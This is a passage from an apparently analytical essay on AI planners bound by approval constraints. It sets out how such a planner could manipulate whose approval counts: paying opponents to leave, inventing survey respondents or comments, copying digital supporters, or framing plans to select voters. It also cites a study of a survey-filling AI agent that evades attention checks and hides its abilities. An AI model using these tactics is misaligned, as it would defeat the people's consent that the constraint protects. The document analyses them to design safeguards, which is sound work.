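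Kazeev and Phan argue mainly that people often reward what they say they don't want. For example, people say they want AI to be honest, but they tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan also argue that a fair procedure can produce bad rules, as when majorities have voted for discrimination. On this approach, a planner would have little reason to try to change its basic standards by changing the population, because those standards depend on facts that stay the same whoever is counted.

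A critic could say that these standards come from one cultural tradition. Kazeev and Phan concede this about their defence of the standards, but answer that each standard can be tested against something other than public opinion, such as whether a forecast comes true. Such tests work well for accuracy but less well for deciding whether to build a dam. An accurate, honest and lawful planner could still flood a valley against the wishes of everyone who lives there. Approval constraints exist to prevent this, and people who want that protection have to decide whose approval counts.

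### Which proposals are most exposed?

The list below ranks the proposals from most to least exposed, based on how much a running system could gain by changing whose approval counts. An outside attacker might rank them differently, since the single overseer would be the easiest to kidnap. The ranking also assumes that all approvers are human. If AI systems could also approve, a developer might be able to add approvers by copying software.

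| Proposal | Whose endorsement counts | Who chooses them | When it counts | Could the system change who counts? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the values of everyone alive | All living people | Developers | Whenever the AI checks | Yes, by affecting who lives | Very high |
| Russell's assistance for many people | All humans | Developers | As the AI learns from behaviour | Yes, unless it keeps counting people who have gone | High |
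| Collective control of development | Everyone affected, or their representatives | Ideally, a democratic process | At each stage | Possibly, once people have deployed it | Medium to high |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Living humans, as they would be if wiser | Programmers, then the extrapolated majority | At the start, and in any later round | Yes, if it repeats the count or the majority tells it to | Medium |
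| Only approved systems may affect people | Everyone the system affects | Nobody directly, as it depends on the system's effects | Before the system affects them | Yes, but openly driving people out needs their approval | Medium |
| Approval-directed agent | One overseer | Developers | Before each action | Only if a successor's ratings would count | Low |
| Statement on Superintelligence | An unspecified public | Whoever judges that the condition is met | Before development | No, because it doesn't exist yet | Low |
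| Anthropic's and OpenAI's surveys | About 1,000 people in each | The companies | Before the company acts on the results | No, and the answers don't bind the company | Very low |
| Fixed standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness | Nobody's, for the standards themselves | Not applicable | Not applicable | It would gain little by doing so | Very low |

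## Can a planner create its own approvers?

Moving 38 supporters into the town takes homes and time. If the vote is an online poll, a planner that writes convincing text could invent 38 residents instead. These fake residents have no claim to a vote, and officials count them only because nobody has noticed they are fake. A planner might one day also create real minds, such as copies of a digital person, and some of those might have a fair claim to a vote. Better identity checks could catch the fake residents, but they wouldn't settle what the town owes the new minds.

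A planner can fake votes by inventing people or by using the names of real ones. Invented supporters enlarge the electorate, so the planner needs 38 of them, the same number as with real newcomers. If it instead votes in the names of residents who oppose the road, it needs only 15 votes, and the turnout looks normal.

### Survey respondents who don't exist

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys while posing as a person. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey it took on an invented person's age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. It also hid its abilities by declining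 97.7% of the tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

A short instruction to favour one party swung the agent's political answers, while its stated party affiliation hardly changed. Westwood then examined seven national polls of about 1,600 respondents each from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. These numbers are small because the race was nearly tied. If 450 of 1,000 people approved of the road in an open survey and the rule required 60%, the planner would need to add 375 fake respondents who all approved.

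Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a managed panel. Companies such as Prolific, which recruits people for online research, track each respondent's identity, device and behaviour over time. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is good. Westwood accepts that an attacker would need accounts and that the panel would have to select them. He also thinks polls that sample people by address or random phone number are probably immune.

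Estimates of the number of fakes vary a lot. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. The study flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Westwood replied that outsiders can't verify these results because Prolific hasn't given them access to its detector.

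Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published their materials and found higher rates. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that caught many agents and very few people. Only 2.4% of the in-person participants failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at MTurk. Some of those who failed may have been real people who looked up or pasted their answers, so these figures aren't a direct count of AI agents.

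The suspect responses also changed the results. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among the people tested in person. Without the suspect responses, MTurk's average fell to 1.22 and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

The five tests caught every agent whose designer hadn't seen them. Four of them never caught an agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise against them. That designer didn't try to get past the fifth, reCAPTCHA, to avoid breaking web browsers' terms and conditions. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues infer that such agents are probably rare, since they would lose money. That is reassuring about people who fill in surveys for the fee,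 but a planner would use the agents to get approvals, and 38 approvals at $6.23 each would cost about $237. If the planner also ran the poll, it would know the tests.

### Comments that nobody sent

Officials may treat comments in a public consultation as evidence of what people want, even though comments aren't votes. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that campaigns over energy projects and environmental rules often use automation and AI to produce comments in bulk.

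In Southern California, more than 20,000 comments opposed a 2025 plan to charge fees on gas heaters. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. When the air pollution agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, five replied, and three of those knew nothing about the messages. The agency's board rejected the plan seven to five.

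Agency insiders believe the comments influenced the board, but other pressures could explain the vote. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty, and the campaign's organiser says almost 40 local governments were opposed. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. In a similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area, a business group paid a software company that uses AI, and the company sent at least 85 letters against a rule on water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that regulators' staff then recommended delaying the rule by a year.

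*New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) describes the state attorney general's review of all 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for a data center. About 60% of the comments were the same letter in favour, sent from 9,000 internet addresses. Another 4,700, mostly opposed, came from 17 addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of officials and organisations, and several of those officials said they hadn't authorised them. The attorney general didn't say who was responsible, and nothing in Bowling's account shows that AI wrote the comments.

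If officials set aside both large groups, only about one comment in seven would remain. But many of the 9,000 addresses may belong to real supporters who used the form letter on the project's website, and they would no longer be counted. The state's environment department had already changed its comment portal in August, after the first reports of fraud (KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026)).

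Investigators could spot the form letters because their text was identical. Federal agencies already use software that groups similar comments, and Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warns that more varied, AI-written comments would strain it. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) provides for labeling mass comments and setting policies on computer-generated ones.

AI could distort a consultation even if nobody meant to cheat. *DOCKET* (2026) analysed 42.3 million comments on US federal rules and also tested language models as commenters. The models' comments sounded like the public's, but mostly made the points that government bodies and companies make. They rarely raised the concerns of unions, advocates or individuals, even when the prompt assigned the model a persona. If thousands of residents asked a chatbot to write their comments, the comments could misrepresent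 residents' concerns even though every sender was real.

### What proof of personhood proves

*Proof of personhood* is a way to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the same system. Some schemes check passports, others rely on existing members to vouch for new ones, and World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans irises. Cryptography can then let someone prove that she is on the list of verified people and hasn't voted yet, without revealing her name.

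Such checks are still uncommon in research. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* reports that most platforms do little to verify that participants are human. If the town adopted a reliable scheme, the planner's 38 invented residents would fail it, and the planner would have to find 38 real people. The price of an approval would rise from a few dollars of computing to whatever a person charges for the use of their identity.

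A test of personhood may do little to stop a planner that can pay real people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global industry of people who fill in surveys for money, and Facebook posts that offer MTurk worker numbers for sale. Brazilian politicians paid outsiders to register in their towns, and those outsiders would have passed any test of personhood because they were real people. The towns would still have needed a separate check on who lived there.

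The scheme also can't show whose opinion a person is giving. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. The study recruited them through Prolific, which checks participants' identity documents. Copying doesn't prove that they used a chatbot, but a verified person can easily pass on a chatbot's answer. When a human helped one commercial AI agent through Zhang and colleagues' survey, a third of the completed surveys passed all five tests, though a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed. A planner could pay residents to approve, or write their answers for them.

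Identity checks also change whose approval counts. A false alarm rate of 2.4% would exclude two or three of the town's 100 residents. Zhang and colleagues discarded several tests because more than 16% of real people failed them. A planner that could choose the test might prefer one of those if its opponents failed it more often than its supporters. Requiring a passport would also favour its supporters if they travelled more. Anyone who controls the list of verified people can add names to it, so the town would have to prevent the planner from controlling the list.

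### When the new voters are real

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider software with experiences and interests of its own. They argue that if such minds are possible, some could have moral claims at least as strong as a human's. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. If every mind had an equal vote, digital minds could soon be an enormous majority and control taxes, benefits and property.

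The same problem would arise if humans could reproduce as quickly, so it doesn't depend on prejudice against machines. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably limit births, perhaps with quotas or by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably also change so that elections didn't depend on who could afford "the largest number of voting-clones". Shulman and Bostrom argue that rules that would be fair for humans with these abilities may also be fair for digital minds.

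In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any chosen cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. They add that minds made through illegal mass copying might have to accept less political power than similar minds with a different origin.

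A planner could also replace opponents with supporters, which would take only 15 swaps in the town. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an operator can delete a digital mind and immediately run a newer one on the same hardware. If the residents were digital, someone who controlled the computers could make these swaps without changing the number of voters.

### What the remedies do to the 38 copies

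Suppose one of the road's 45 supporters is a digital person who is willing to be copied. With 38 copies, 83 of 138 voters approve, which is just over 60%. Each remedy changes how many copies the planner needs:

| Rule for copies | Copies needed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A full vote for each copy | 38 | Rewards whoever makes the most copies |
| At most 10 copies in the whole town | 10 aren't enough | Somebody has to detect illegal copies |
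| At most one copy of each resident | 38, if only supporters are copied | Leads to a race between the two sides |
| Half a vote for each copy | 75 | Only doubles the number |
| One vote shared by the original and all copies | No number is enough | Opponents can be copied and altered |
| Less weight for similar minds | From 38 to no number, depending on similarity | Somebody has to define similarity |

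**Limits on copying.** A limit of ten copies in total would leave the road with 55 approvals out of 110, 11 short of the 60% threshold. A limit of one copy per resident is weaker. If all the residents are digital, 38 supporters could make one copy each, which would be enough to pass the plan. Opponents could also copy themselves. At a 60% threshold, two new opponents cancel out three new supporters, so a high threshold favours the side that wants to block the plan. If all 100 residents made a copy, support would return to 45%.

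A bond or fee leaves the number at 38 but makes each copy more expensive. In the earlier example, the planner would pay at most 1.05 per arrival to get plan A approved, so a higher charge would remove the incentive. But the charge would have to rise with the plan's value, which the people setting it may not know.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies of herself might have to share her voting power with them. If the supporter and her 38 copies share one vote, each has 1/39 of a vote and support for the road stays at 45%. Making more copies wouldn't change that. The rule also covers a mind designed from scratch if it has to share its creator's vote. If a planner has no vote, the minds it creates would get none from it.

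Even if copies share the original person's single vote, a planner could gain approvals by copying the road's opponents. If it secretly made nine copies of a digital opponent and edited them to like the road, nine tenths of her vote would support it. Doing this to 17 opponents would add 15.3 approvals, enough to pass the plan, while the total number of votes stayed at 100. A shared vote therefore protects people only if nobody can copy them without their consent. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying among the abuses that could happen unseen inside a computer.

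**Weights that fall with similarity.** Others have proposed giving voters less weight the more they resemble other voters. In one simple version, an original and her copies form a family of *m* minds, and any two of them have a similarity of *r*, from 0 for unrelated minds to 1 for identical ones. The family's total weight is

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

Identical copies add nothing, because a family of them always has a total weight of 1. Minds with no similarity count fully, so 38 would be enough. If *r* is 0.5, one supporter's family can never weigh as much as 2, however large it grows. But the planner could make 10 copies of each of the 45 supporters, or 450 copies in all. Each family of 11 would then weigh about 1.83, and the road would reach exactly 60% approval.

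The planner could also make the copies less alike in ways that don't affect the vote, such as their favourite colours, hobbies and manner of speaking. Brookings describes the same weakness in software that groups comments by their wording. A measure based only on opinions would be harder to game but would penalise people for agreeing with each other.

Similarity weighting could get the road approved even without any copies. Suppose 35 of the 55 opponents belong to one close-knit congregation, and the measure gives any two of them a similarity of 0.1. Together they would count as about 8 people instead of 35. If the measure treated everyone else as unrelated, the road's 45 supporters would hold almost 62% of the total weight. Whoever designed the measure could therefore reduce the opponents' weight without making anyone leave town or taking away anyone's vote.

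### Wronging new minds or rewarding their makers

A copy who receives 1/39 of a vote has a reasonable complaint. She didn't choose to be made, she may soon have different friends and opinions from the original, and the town's decisions affect her as much as anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom hold that beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Human societies have often denied people rights because of their origins, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that privileges for humans could repeat those wrongs.

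But if each copy gets a full vote, the planner can get its road by making 38 of them. Bostrom and Shulman answer that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. The town could protect the copies from harm and count their welfare in its decisions, but limit their votes to discourage mass copying. However, the copies would then lose voting power under a rule meant to deter their maker. Regulating the creation of copies avoids this problem as long as people obey the law, because the rule applies before there is anyone to lose a vote. Once someone has made illegal copies, the town must again decide whether to limit their votes.

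It may seem fairer to let a copy vote only once it has lived long enough to develop its own views. Parents already raise children who tend to share their politics, and those children get a vote at 18. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would gain 18 years of experience in less than a week. Waiting 18 calendar years would stop the planner from winning this vote, but the copy would live through 18,000 years without representation.

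The copies' consent can't settle the matter either, because a planner that can make minds that love the road can also make minds that are happy to have no vote. Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent may not protect a mind whose maker engineered that consent.

Nobody knows whether any existing AI system has experiences, and Bostrom and Shulman consider the question open. A town that requires proof of human personhood excludes every digital mind, even one with a claim to vote. This keeps out counterfeits, and for now it probably wrongs few beings or none. If digital minds with a real claim appear later, the requirement will exclude them too, without anyone having decided that it should.

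Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to keep humans safe and will uphold the rules that protect them. This might work and might benefit both humans and digital minds. But it is also a way to win every future vote by choosing the voters in advance, and a planner with a worse aim could use the same method.

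## When is it legitimate to change who approves?

Countries that gave women the vote changed their electorates far more than Alabama or Westminster did, and few people now think they were wrong. Changing who approves therefore can't be wrong in itself.

A selfish motive doesn't always make it wrong to change who approves, either. Suppose that only the town's 60 men could vote, and 24 of them (40%) approved of the road. If 36 of the 40 women also approve, giving women the vote raises approval to 60%. A planner might campaign for women's suffrage only to get the road approved, and the women would still be entitled to vote. Baum warns that designers can choose a defensible rule for an indefensible reason. This planner's motive is a problem because it would have campaigned just as hard to keep women from voting if they had disliked the road.

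### The boundary problem

If the town held a vote on whether women should vote, somebody would first have to decide whether women could take part, and a vote on that would raise the same question again. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius credits the early work on it to Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan. Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost ignored the problem, and he also thought that democratic ideas give no definite answer to it. Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory can't settle disputes about boundaries, because a vote presupposes a group of voters.

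The Good Friday Agreement raised this problem in practice. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved it in referendums, while the UK government acted for people in Great Britain. A unionist and an Irish nationalist could both have been sincere democrats and still have disagreed about who should vote. The unionist might have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone, and the nationalist might have called either boundary a kind of gerrymandering.

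Arrhenius thinks Whelan and Dahl were too pessimistic. Democrats can work out who ought to vote by argument and evidence, as with any other moral question. They don't need a vote to do it, just as utilitarians don't use the principle of maximising well-being to work out what well-being is. Arrhenius adds that if only a democratic decision could justify introducing democracy, no undemocratic country could ever justifiably introduce it.

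Existing voters also have a reason to refuse newcomers, who dilute their power. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, recalls that before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* expected the middle-class men about to gain the vote to help poorer men get it too. Once the middle-class men had it, they were not eager to share it. A rule that current voters must approve any change to the electorate would stop a planner from adding supporters, but it would also have let men keep women from voting for as long as they liked.

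### The people a decision affects and the people it binds

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Arrhenius supports the principle with the example of Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes chose the site through their parliament, and Danes had hardly any influence, although a serious accident would arguably have hurt them most.

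The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that a say need not be a vote. The suitors may plead their case, and she has a veto. This answers the objection, but it also means the principle is of little use until we know which interests deserve a veto, which a vote and which only a hearing.

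Under the *all-subjected principle*, everyone legally bound by a decision should have a say in it. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, cites Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that women who could be sent to the scaffold should be able to enter the legislature. This is a powerful argument for women's suffrage, and it doesn't depend on predicting a law's effects.

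However, exercising authority or force over people doesn't always require their consent. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, points out that you may keep an intruder out of your home without giving him a vote, and a teacher may set an exam without polling her pupils. The all-subjected principle also gives the Danes no say, since Swedish law doesn't bind them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-affected principle has to supplement it in any case.

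A planner could exploit either principle. If everyone bound by the town's laws has a vote, moving the road doesn't change who votes, but the planner could pay opponents to leave town, and they would lose their say. Under the all-affected principle, opponents paid to leave should keep their say, because a plan that includes the payments clearly affects them. But the planner could still change who votes by changing the plan, as in the earlier example of moving the road across town.

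### Choosing the voters by choosing the plan

Robert Goodin drew attention to this problem in 2007. As Lagerspetz explains Goodin's argument, we often can't tell whom a decision affects until we know what the decision is.

Suppose the town has a grant for one clinic, and half of its 100 residents live on each side of the river. A clinic on either side would change only the lives of the 50 people who live there, and 45 of them want it. If the rule counts only people whose lives the chosen plan would change, either clinic passes with 90%. The planner's choice of site determines whose approval counts, so it can build whichever clinic suits its own objective. If all 100 residents voted and 10 southerners approved of the northern clinic, it would get 55% and fail the 60% rule.

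Arrhenius answers this simple version by saying that a decision affects you if it matters to you which of the available options wins. With both clinics on the list, southerners could lose the one they want, so they get a say. The electorate therefore depends on the options, not on the result. But a planner that writes the list can still choose the voters. If it offers only a northern clinic or no clinic, southerners have nothing at stake and lose their vote. Arrhenius counts control of the agenda as a form of influence, so a full version of his theory would have to limit that control.

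Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Because money for a clinic could be spent on almost anything, this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He accepted that this was impractical but wanted institutions to come as close to it as they could.

Goodin's rule would stop the planner from choosing voters through its plans. The same electorate would vote on every plan, and it would still include opponents who left town. The planner could change the electorate only through births, deaths or new kinds of voter.

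But people with little at stake could then outvote those with a lot. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that matters to 1,000 people, with a million others also allowed to vote. Goodin argued that the million would do no harm, because people with no stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. But a million random votes don't cancel exactly, and one side leads by more than 1,000 about a third of the time. Even if the 1,000 people with a stake all agreed, they would get their way only about 84% of the time. If they split 600 to 400, their majority would win about 58% of the time.

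A high threshold makes this much worse. A million random votes keep approval very close to 50%, so under a 60% rule the plan would fail even if all 1,000 wanted it. The problem disappears if people with no stake abstain and the rule counts only ballots cast. Lagerspetz doubts they would abstain, because people often vote out of prejudice or disapproval of how others live.

He also argues that Goodin's ideal is a poor guide when we can't reach it. If asking all of humanity is impossible, it doesn't follow that asking the whole country is better than asking the town.

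Arrhenius would instead adjust people's influence to the probability that they have something at stake, so most people would have almost no influence over most decisions. This is more workable, but somebody has to estimate the stakes. Farzulla, whose consent rule also requires such estimates, warns researchers not to determine who counts by which dataset is convenient. The planner will often have the most detailed data, but it also has an obvious interest in the result.

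### People who exist only because of the plan

A plan can also create people who will later approve of it. Suppose the road leads to a new housing estate, where 38 children are born and grow up glad that the town built the road. Counting them alongside the original residents would raise approval past 60%, just as adding 38 copies of a supporter would, although their approval would come a generation late. Governments have long tried to influence who is born. Baum mentions Israeli fertility policies aimed partly at keeping a Jewish majority, and the many countries that have forcibly sterilised people to limit the size of particular groups.

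The children can't take part in the original vote. Somebody could speak for them, and Lagerspetz thinks this might improve the decision, but he doesn't count it as participation because the unborn can't authorise a representative. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out doesn't violate the all-affected principle. A well-known argument for views of this kind is that a large project changes who meets whom and when they have children, so a different project would have led to different people rather than to better or worse lives for the same people.

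The children's approval seems unlikely to justify the road afterwards, because almost any plan that leads to decent lives could be justified in this way. If the town had built a reservoir instead, other children would have grown up beside the lake and been glad of it. The children raised under each plan would approve of it, so their approval can't show which plan was better. It also can't replace the consent of the 55 residents who refused. If the planner designed its approvers to approve, as it might with digital minds, their approval counts for even less.

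The children's welfare may still count in favour of the road. Many philosophers think that adding good lives makes the world better, even though nobody would have missed out if those lives had never begun. But that is a reason to think the plan is good, and an approval constraint requires that people have agreed to it.

Complaints seem to matter more than endorsements. If fumes from the road made the children ill, few people would dismiss their complaint on the grounds that they owe their existence to the road. It is surprisingly hard to say why the complaint counts if the road hasn't made them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

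### Baum's three standards

Baum suggests three standards for judging an attempt to change a collective decision. It may be good or bad according to (A) whether the existing process of collective choice supports it, (B) whether it improves the rules on standing, measurement or aggregation, or (C) an ethical theory that doesn't depend on collective choice. Women's suffrage is his example of a change that is good under B. Applied to the cases so far, the standards give these answers:

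| Change | A: existing process | B: better rules | C: independent ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving women the vote | Good only if the existing process supports it | Good | Good on most theories |
| Forcibly keeping eligible people from voting | Bad where it is illegal | Bad | Bad on most theories |
| Killing opponents | Bad where it is illegal | Neutral if only the living count | Bad on most theories |
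| Paying 25 opponents to leave | No objection if the payments are lawful | Neutral | Theories disagree |

The standards are least helpful in the last case, which a careful planner would be most likely to bring about. The 25 who leave may be happy with the deal, but the 30 opponents who stay have a complaint. They had enough allies to block the road until the planner paid those allies to leave. The plan could still be justified under a theory that counts only welfare, if the road and the grants do more good than harm.

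Valentini's discussion of Brexit suggests a reason to object. She is an Italian citizen who was living in Britain in 2016 and couldn't vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union. This troubled her more than having no vote in that year's US presidential election, although she thought the American result mattered more to her. She explains this partly by saying that it would have been feasible to include long-term EU residents. She had also moved to Britain on the understanding that her EU rights would last, and Britain then changed the terms without giving her a say.

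The 30 remaining opponents could say something similar. Valentini concedes that EU countries always had the right to leave, so it is debatable whether the terms changed. The planner could likewise say that residents always knew their neighbours might move. But the residents probably didn't expect the party seeking their approval to pay for those moves.

Society's collective values can't settle who has standing. Suppose 20 of the town's 60 men and all 40 women support women's suffrage. The proposal loses with 33% if only men are counted, but wins with 60% if all adults are. Anyone who uses either result to decide the question must already have a view on whether women should count. Baum argues that collective values also can't supply the standard for distinguishing good manipulation from bad.

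One response is to give collective choice a smaller role. Baum suggests that an AI system could mainly promote welfare and follow society's choices where doing so would reduce welfare only slightly. But he notes that people could manipulate such a system too, for instance by changing how much happiness some beings can feel.

### Can public approval justify an AI's values at all?

In 2025 philosophers were also debating whether the public should choose an AI system's values. Gabriel and Keeling worried that aligning AI with one moral scheme could impose values on people unjustly. Huang and colleagues warned that without a broad democratic process, AI may serve particular groups. Schuster and Kilov objected that existing proposals, such as training on human ratings, aren't really democratic.

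Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that such techniques put values into a system but don't settle who should choose them. They think the best argument for letting the public choose is that it could prevent illegitimate coercion. Supporters of this argument must show that an AI's values can coerce people, that this coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that relying on experts could not solve the problem.

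Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at every step. An AI assistant that refuses to buy you meat coerces you only if you have no real alternative, such as using another assistant or going to the shop yourself. A democratic process also needs rules, and some people may reasonably reject those rules before it begins, which is much like the boundary problem. Experts might avoid coercion by ensuring that people can choose among AI systems with different values. Steingrüber and Baum expect that a combination of expert judgment and public participation will often work best.

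Their first difficulty is less serious for a planner that builds roads, because the whole town gets the same road, whereas a resident who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another. The case for requiring approval is therefore stronger for such a planner than for a personal assistant.

Some people instead value votes because large groups can be good at finding the right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this if voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Reshaping undermines that argument. If a planner selects voters because they will approve, their approval is very little evidence that the plan is good.

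### What the positions agree on

These writers disagree about how wide an electorate should be and whether one principle can fit every decision, but none of their principles makes a person's standing depend on how she would vote on the plan. Women had a claim to vote whether or not they supported the road. A planner would fail this test if it offered grants only to opponents, but might pass if it offered them to everyone living near the noise.

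Goodin, Arrhenius and Valentini also base standing on something other than the interests of whoever wants the plan approved. Goodin considers every possible decision, Arrhenius considers what people have at stake, and Valentini considers the purpose of the practice and the terms on which people joined it. If the planner can choose the facts that determine who votes, it is partly approving its own plan.

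People who lose their right to vote still have their other claims. Valentini thinks that decision-makers should usually consider the interests of people who have no vote, and Arrhenius would give such people other kinds of influence. The town should therefore still listen to residents who accepted grants to leave, especially if the planner arranged their departure to win the vote.

Finally, some rights don't depend on who is in the electorate. Eisler argues in *Alignment, Autonomy, and Democratic Consent* that elections give a government legitimate power only if people have basic rights that collective preferences can't override, such as free speech and free association. Arrhenius and Valentini likewise hold that individual rights should be protected from other people's votes. A planner that silenced its critics would therefore act wrongly even if it had changed the electorate by fair means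 and everyone left in it approved.

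## Which rules remove the incentive, and what does each cost?

Even after a town settles who should have a vote, a planner may gain by changing who those people are. A rule removes that incentive if changing the population never gets an extra plan approved. In the earlier notation, *R*, the set of plans that pass once the planner can change who approves, must equal *F*, the set that the baseline population would approve. Several rules come close to this, but each blocks some good plans, excludes some people, or depends on someone the planner might influence.

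### A fixed list of approvers

The simplest rule is to list the 100 residents by name before the planner starts work and require approval from 60 of them. Anyone who has left or died by the time of the vote counts as not approving. Removing an opponent then leaves both the number of approvals and the total unchanged, and newcomers don't count. After 25 departures, 38 arrivals or 15 replacements, the road still has 45 approvals out of 100. The planner also can't poll only the north side of the river, because it has to ask everyone on the list.

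But the list shrinks as people leave or die. If it loses 5% each year, about 60 people remain after ten years, and a plan needs all of them to approve it. A year later about 57 remain and no plan can pass. The town therefore has to draw up a new list from time to time, and a planner that knows the date can offer its housing grants the year before.

Letting former residents keep their votes would slow this decay but make the grants useful to the planner again, because opponents who have moved away no longer have to live beside the road. If 15 of the 25 switch to approving the plan, it has its 60 approvals. Counting people who have left as refusals prevents the planner from gaining approvals this way, but it denies a vote to people who may have a fair claim to one.

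It also gives the plan's opponents a reason to drive out its supporters. If 62 people on the list approve, a rival can block the plan by getting three of them to leave. In Baum's example of two countries, the attackers could no longer get an AI to follow their values by killing everyone else, because the dead would count as refusing. But they could block every future plan by killing 41 of every 100 people on the list. An AI that can do nothing is less useful to an attacker than one that obeys, so the rule probably makes such an attack less likely.

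### Counting the baseline population

A less rigid rule counts the approvals that the baseline population would have given. It applies the counterfactual method of Armstrong and colleagues to voters, and it lets the electorate change for reasons unconnected with the planner. Its drawback is that somebody has to estimate who would have lived in the town if the planner had done nothing.

A rough estimate of how many opponents would have left anyway is sometimes enough. If five of the 25 who left would have done so, the baseline population is 95, and the road's 45 approvals are 47% of it. The road passes only if all 25 would have left anyway.

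The rule is least reliable when the vote is close, because the planner then needs to move only a few people. If 57 of the 100 residents approve, it is enough for five opponents to leave, because 57 is 60% of 95. In a town where two to ten people leave in an ordinary year, nobody would notice five departures. A forecaster might notice that all five opposed the road, which would happen by chance only about once in 70 times, but not if the ballot were secret.

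The planner shouldn't make the forecast, since it gains from one that attributes every departure to chance. An independent forecaster could look at similar towns without a planner. She would still have to guess the votes of people who would have moved in but didn't, because nobody can find them to ask.

Someone also has to choose the baseline. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limits on how far an AI system may shift people's preferences from a baseline, and they note that the right one depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be what a human tutor would do. They also warn that doing nothing is a poor baseline where harms such as discrimination already exist. If the town's men would never have let women vote, the population under that baseline contains no women, so the approval of women who got the vote with the planner's help would not count.

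### Asking the old members and the new ones

A third rule requires 60% approval from the old membership and from the new one:

| What the planner does | New membership | Old membership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 25 opponents | 45 of 75 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | Fails |
| Adds 38 supporters | 83 of 138 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | Fails |
| Replaces 15 opponents | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | Fails |
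| Removes 25 opponents, 15 of whom then stop objecting | 45 of 75 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | Passes |

This rule needs no forecast and, unlike a fixed list, gives newcomers a say. It has the same weakness as a list on which former residents keep their votes. In the last row, the 30 opponents who stayed lose the vote because the planner gave their former allies a reason to stop caring.

Requiring approval from both the old and the new membership also blocks more plans than requiring it from one. Suppose 62 of the 100 old members approve of a plan, but 20 newcomers have since arrived and all dislike it. The plan now has 62 approvals out of 120, or 52%, and fails to reach the required 60%. If the planner gets 17 of the newcomers to leave, the plan has 62 approvals out of 103, just over 60%, and passes. The double vote ensures that no plan passes without the old members' approval, but a planner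 can still gain by removing newcomers who oppose a plan the old members like.

### Letting members choose members

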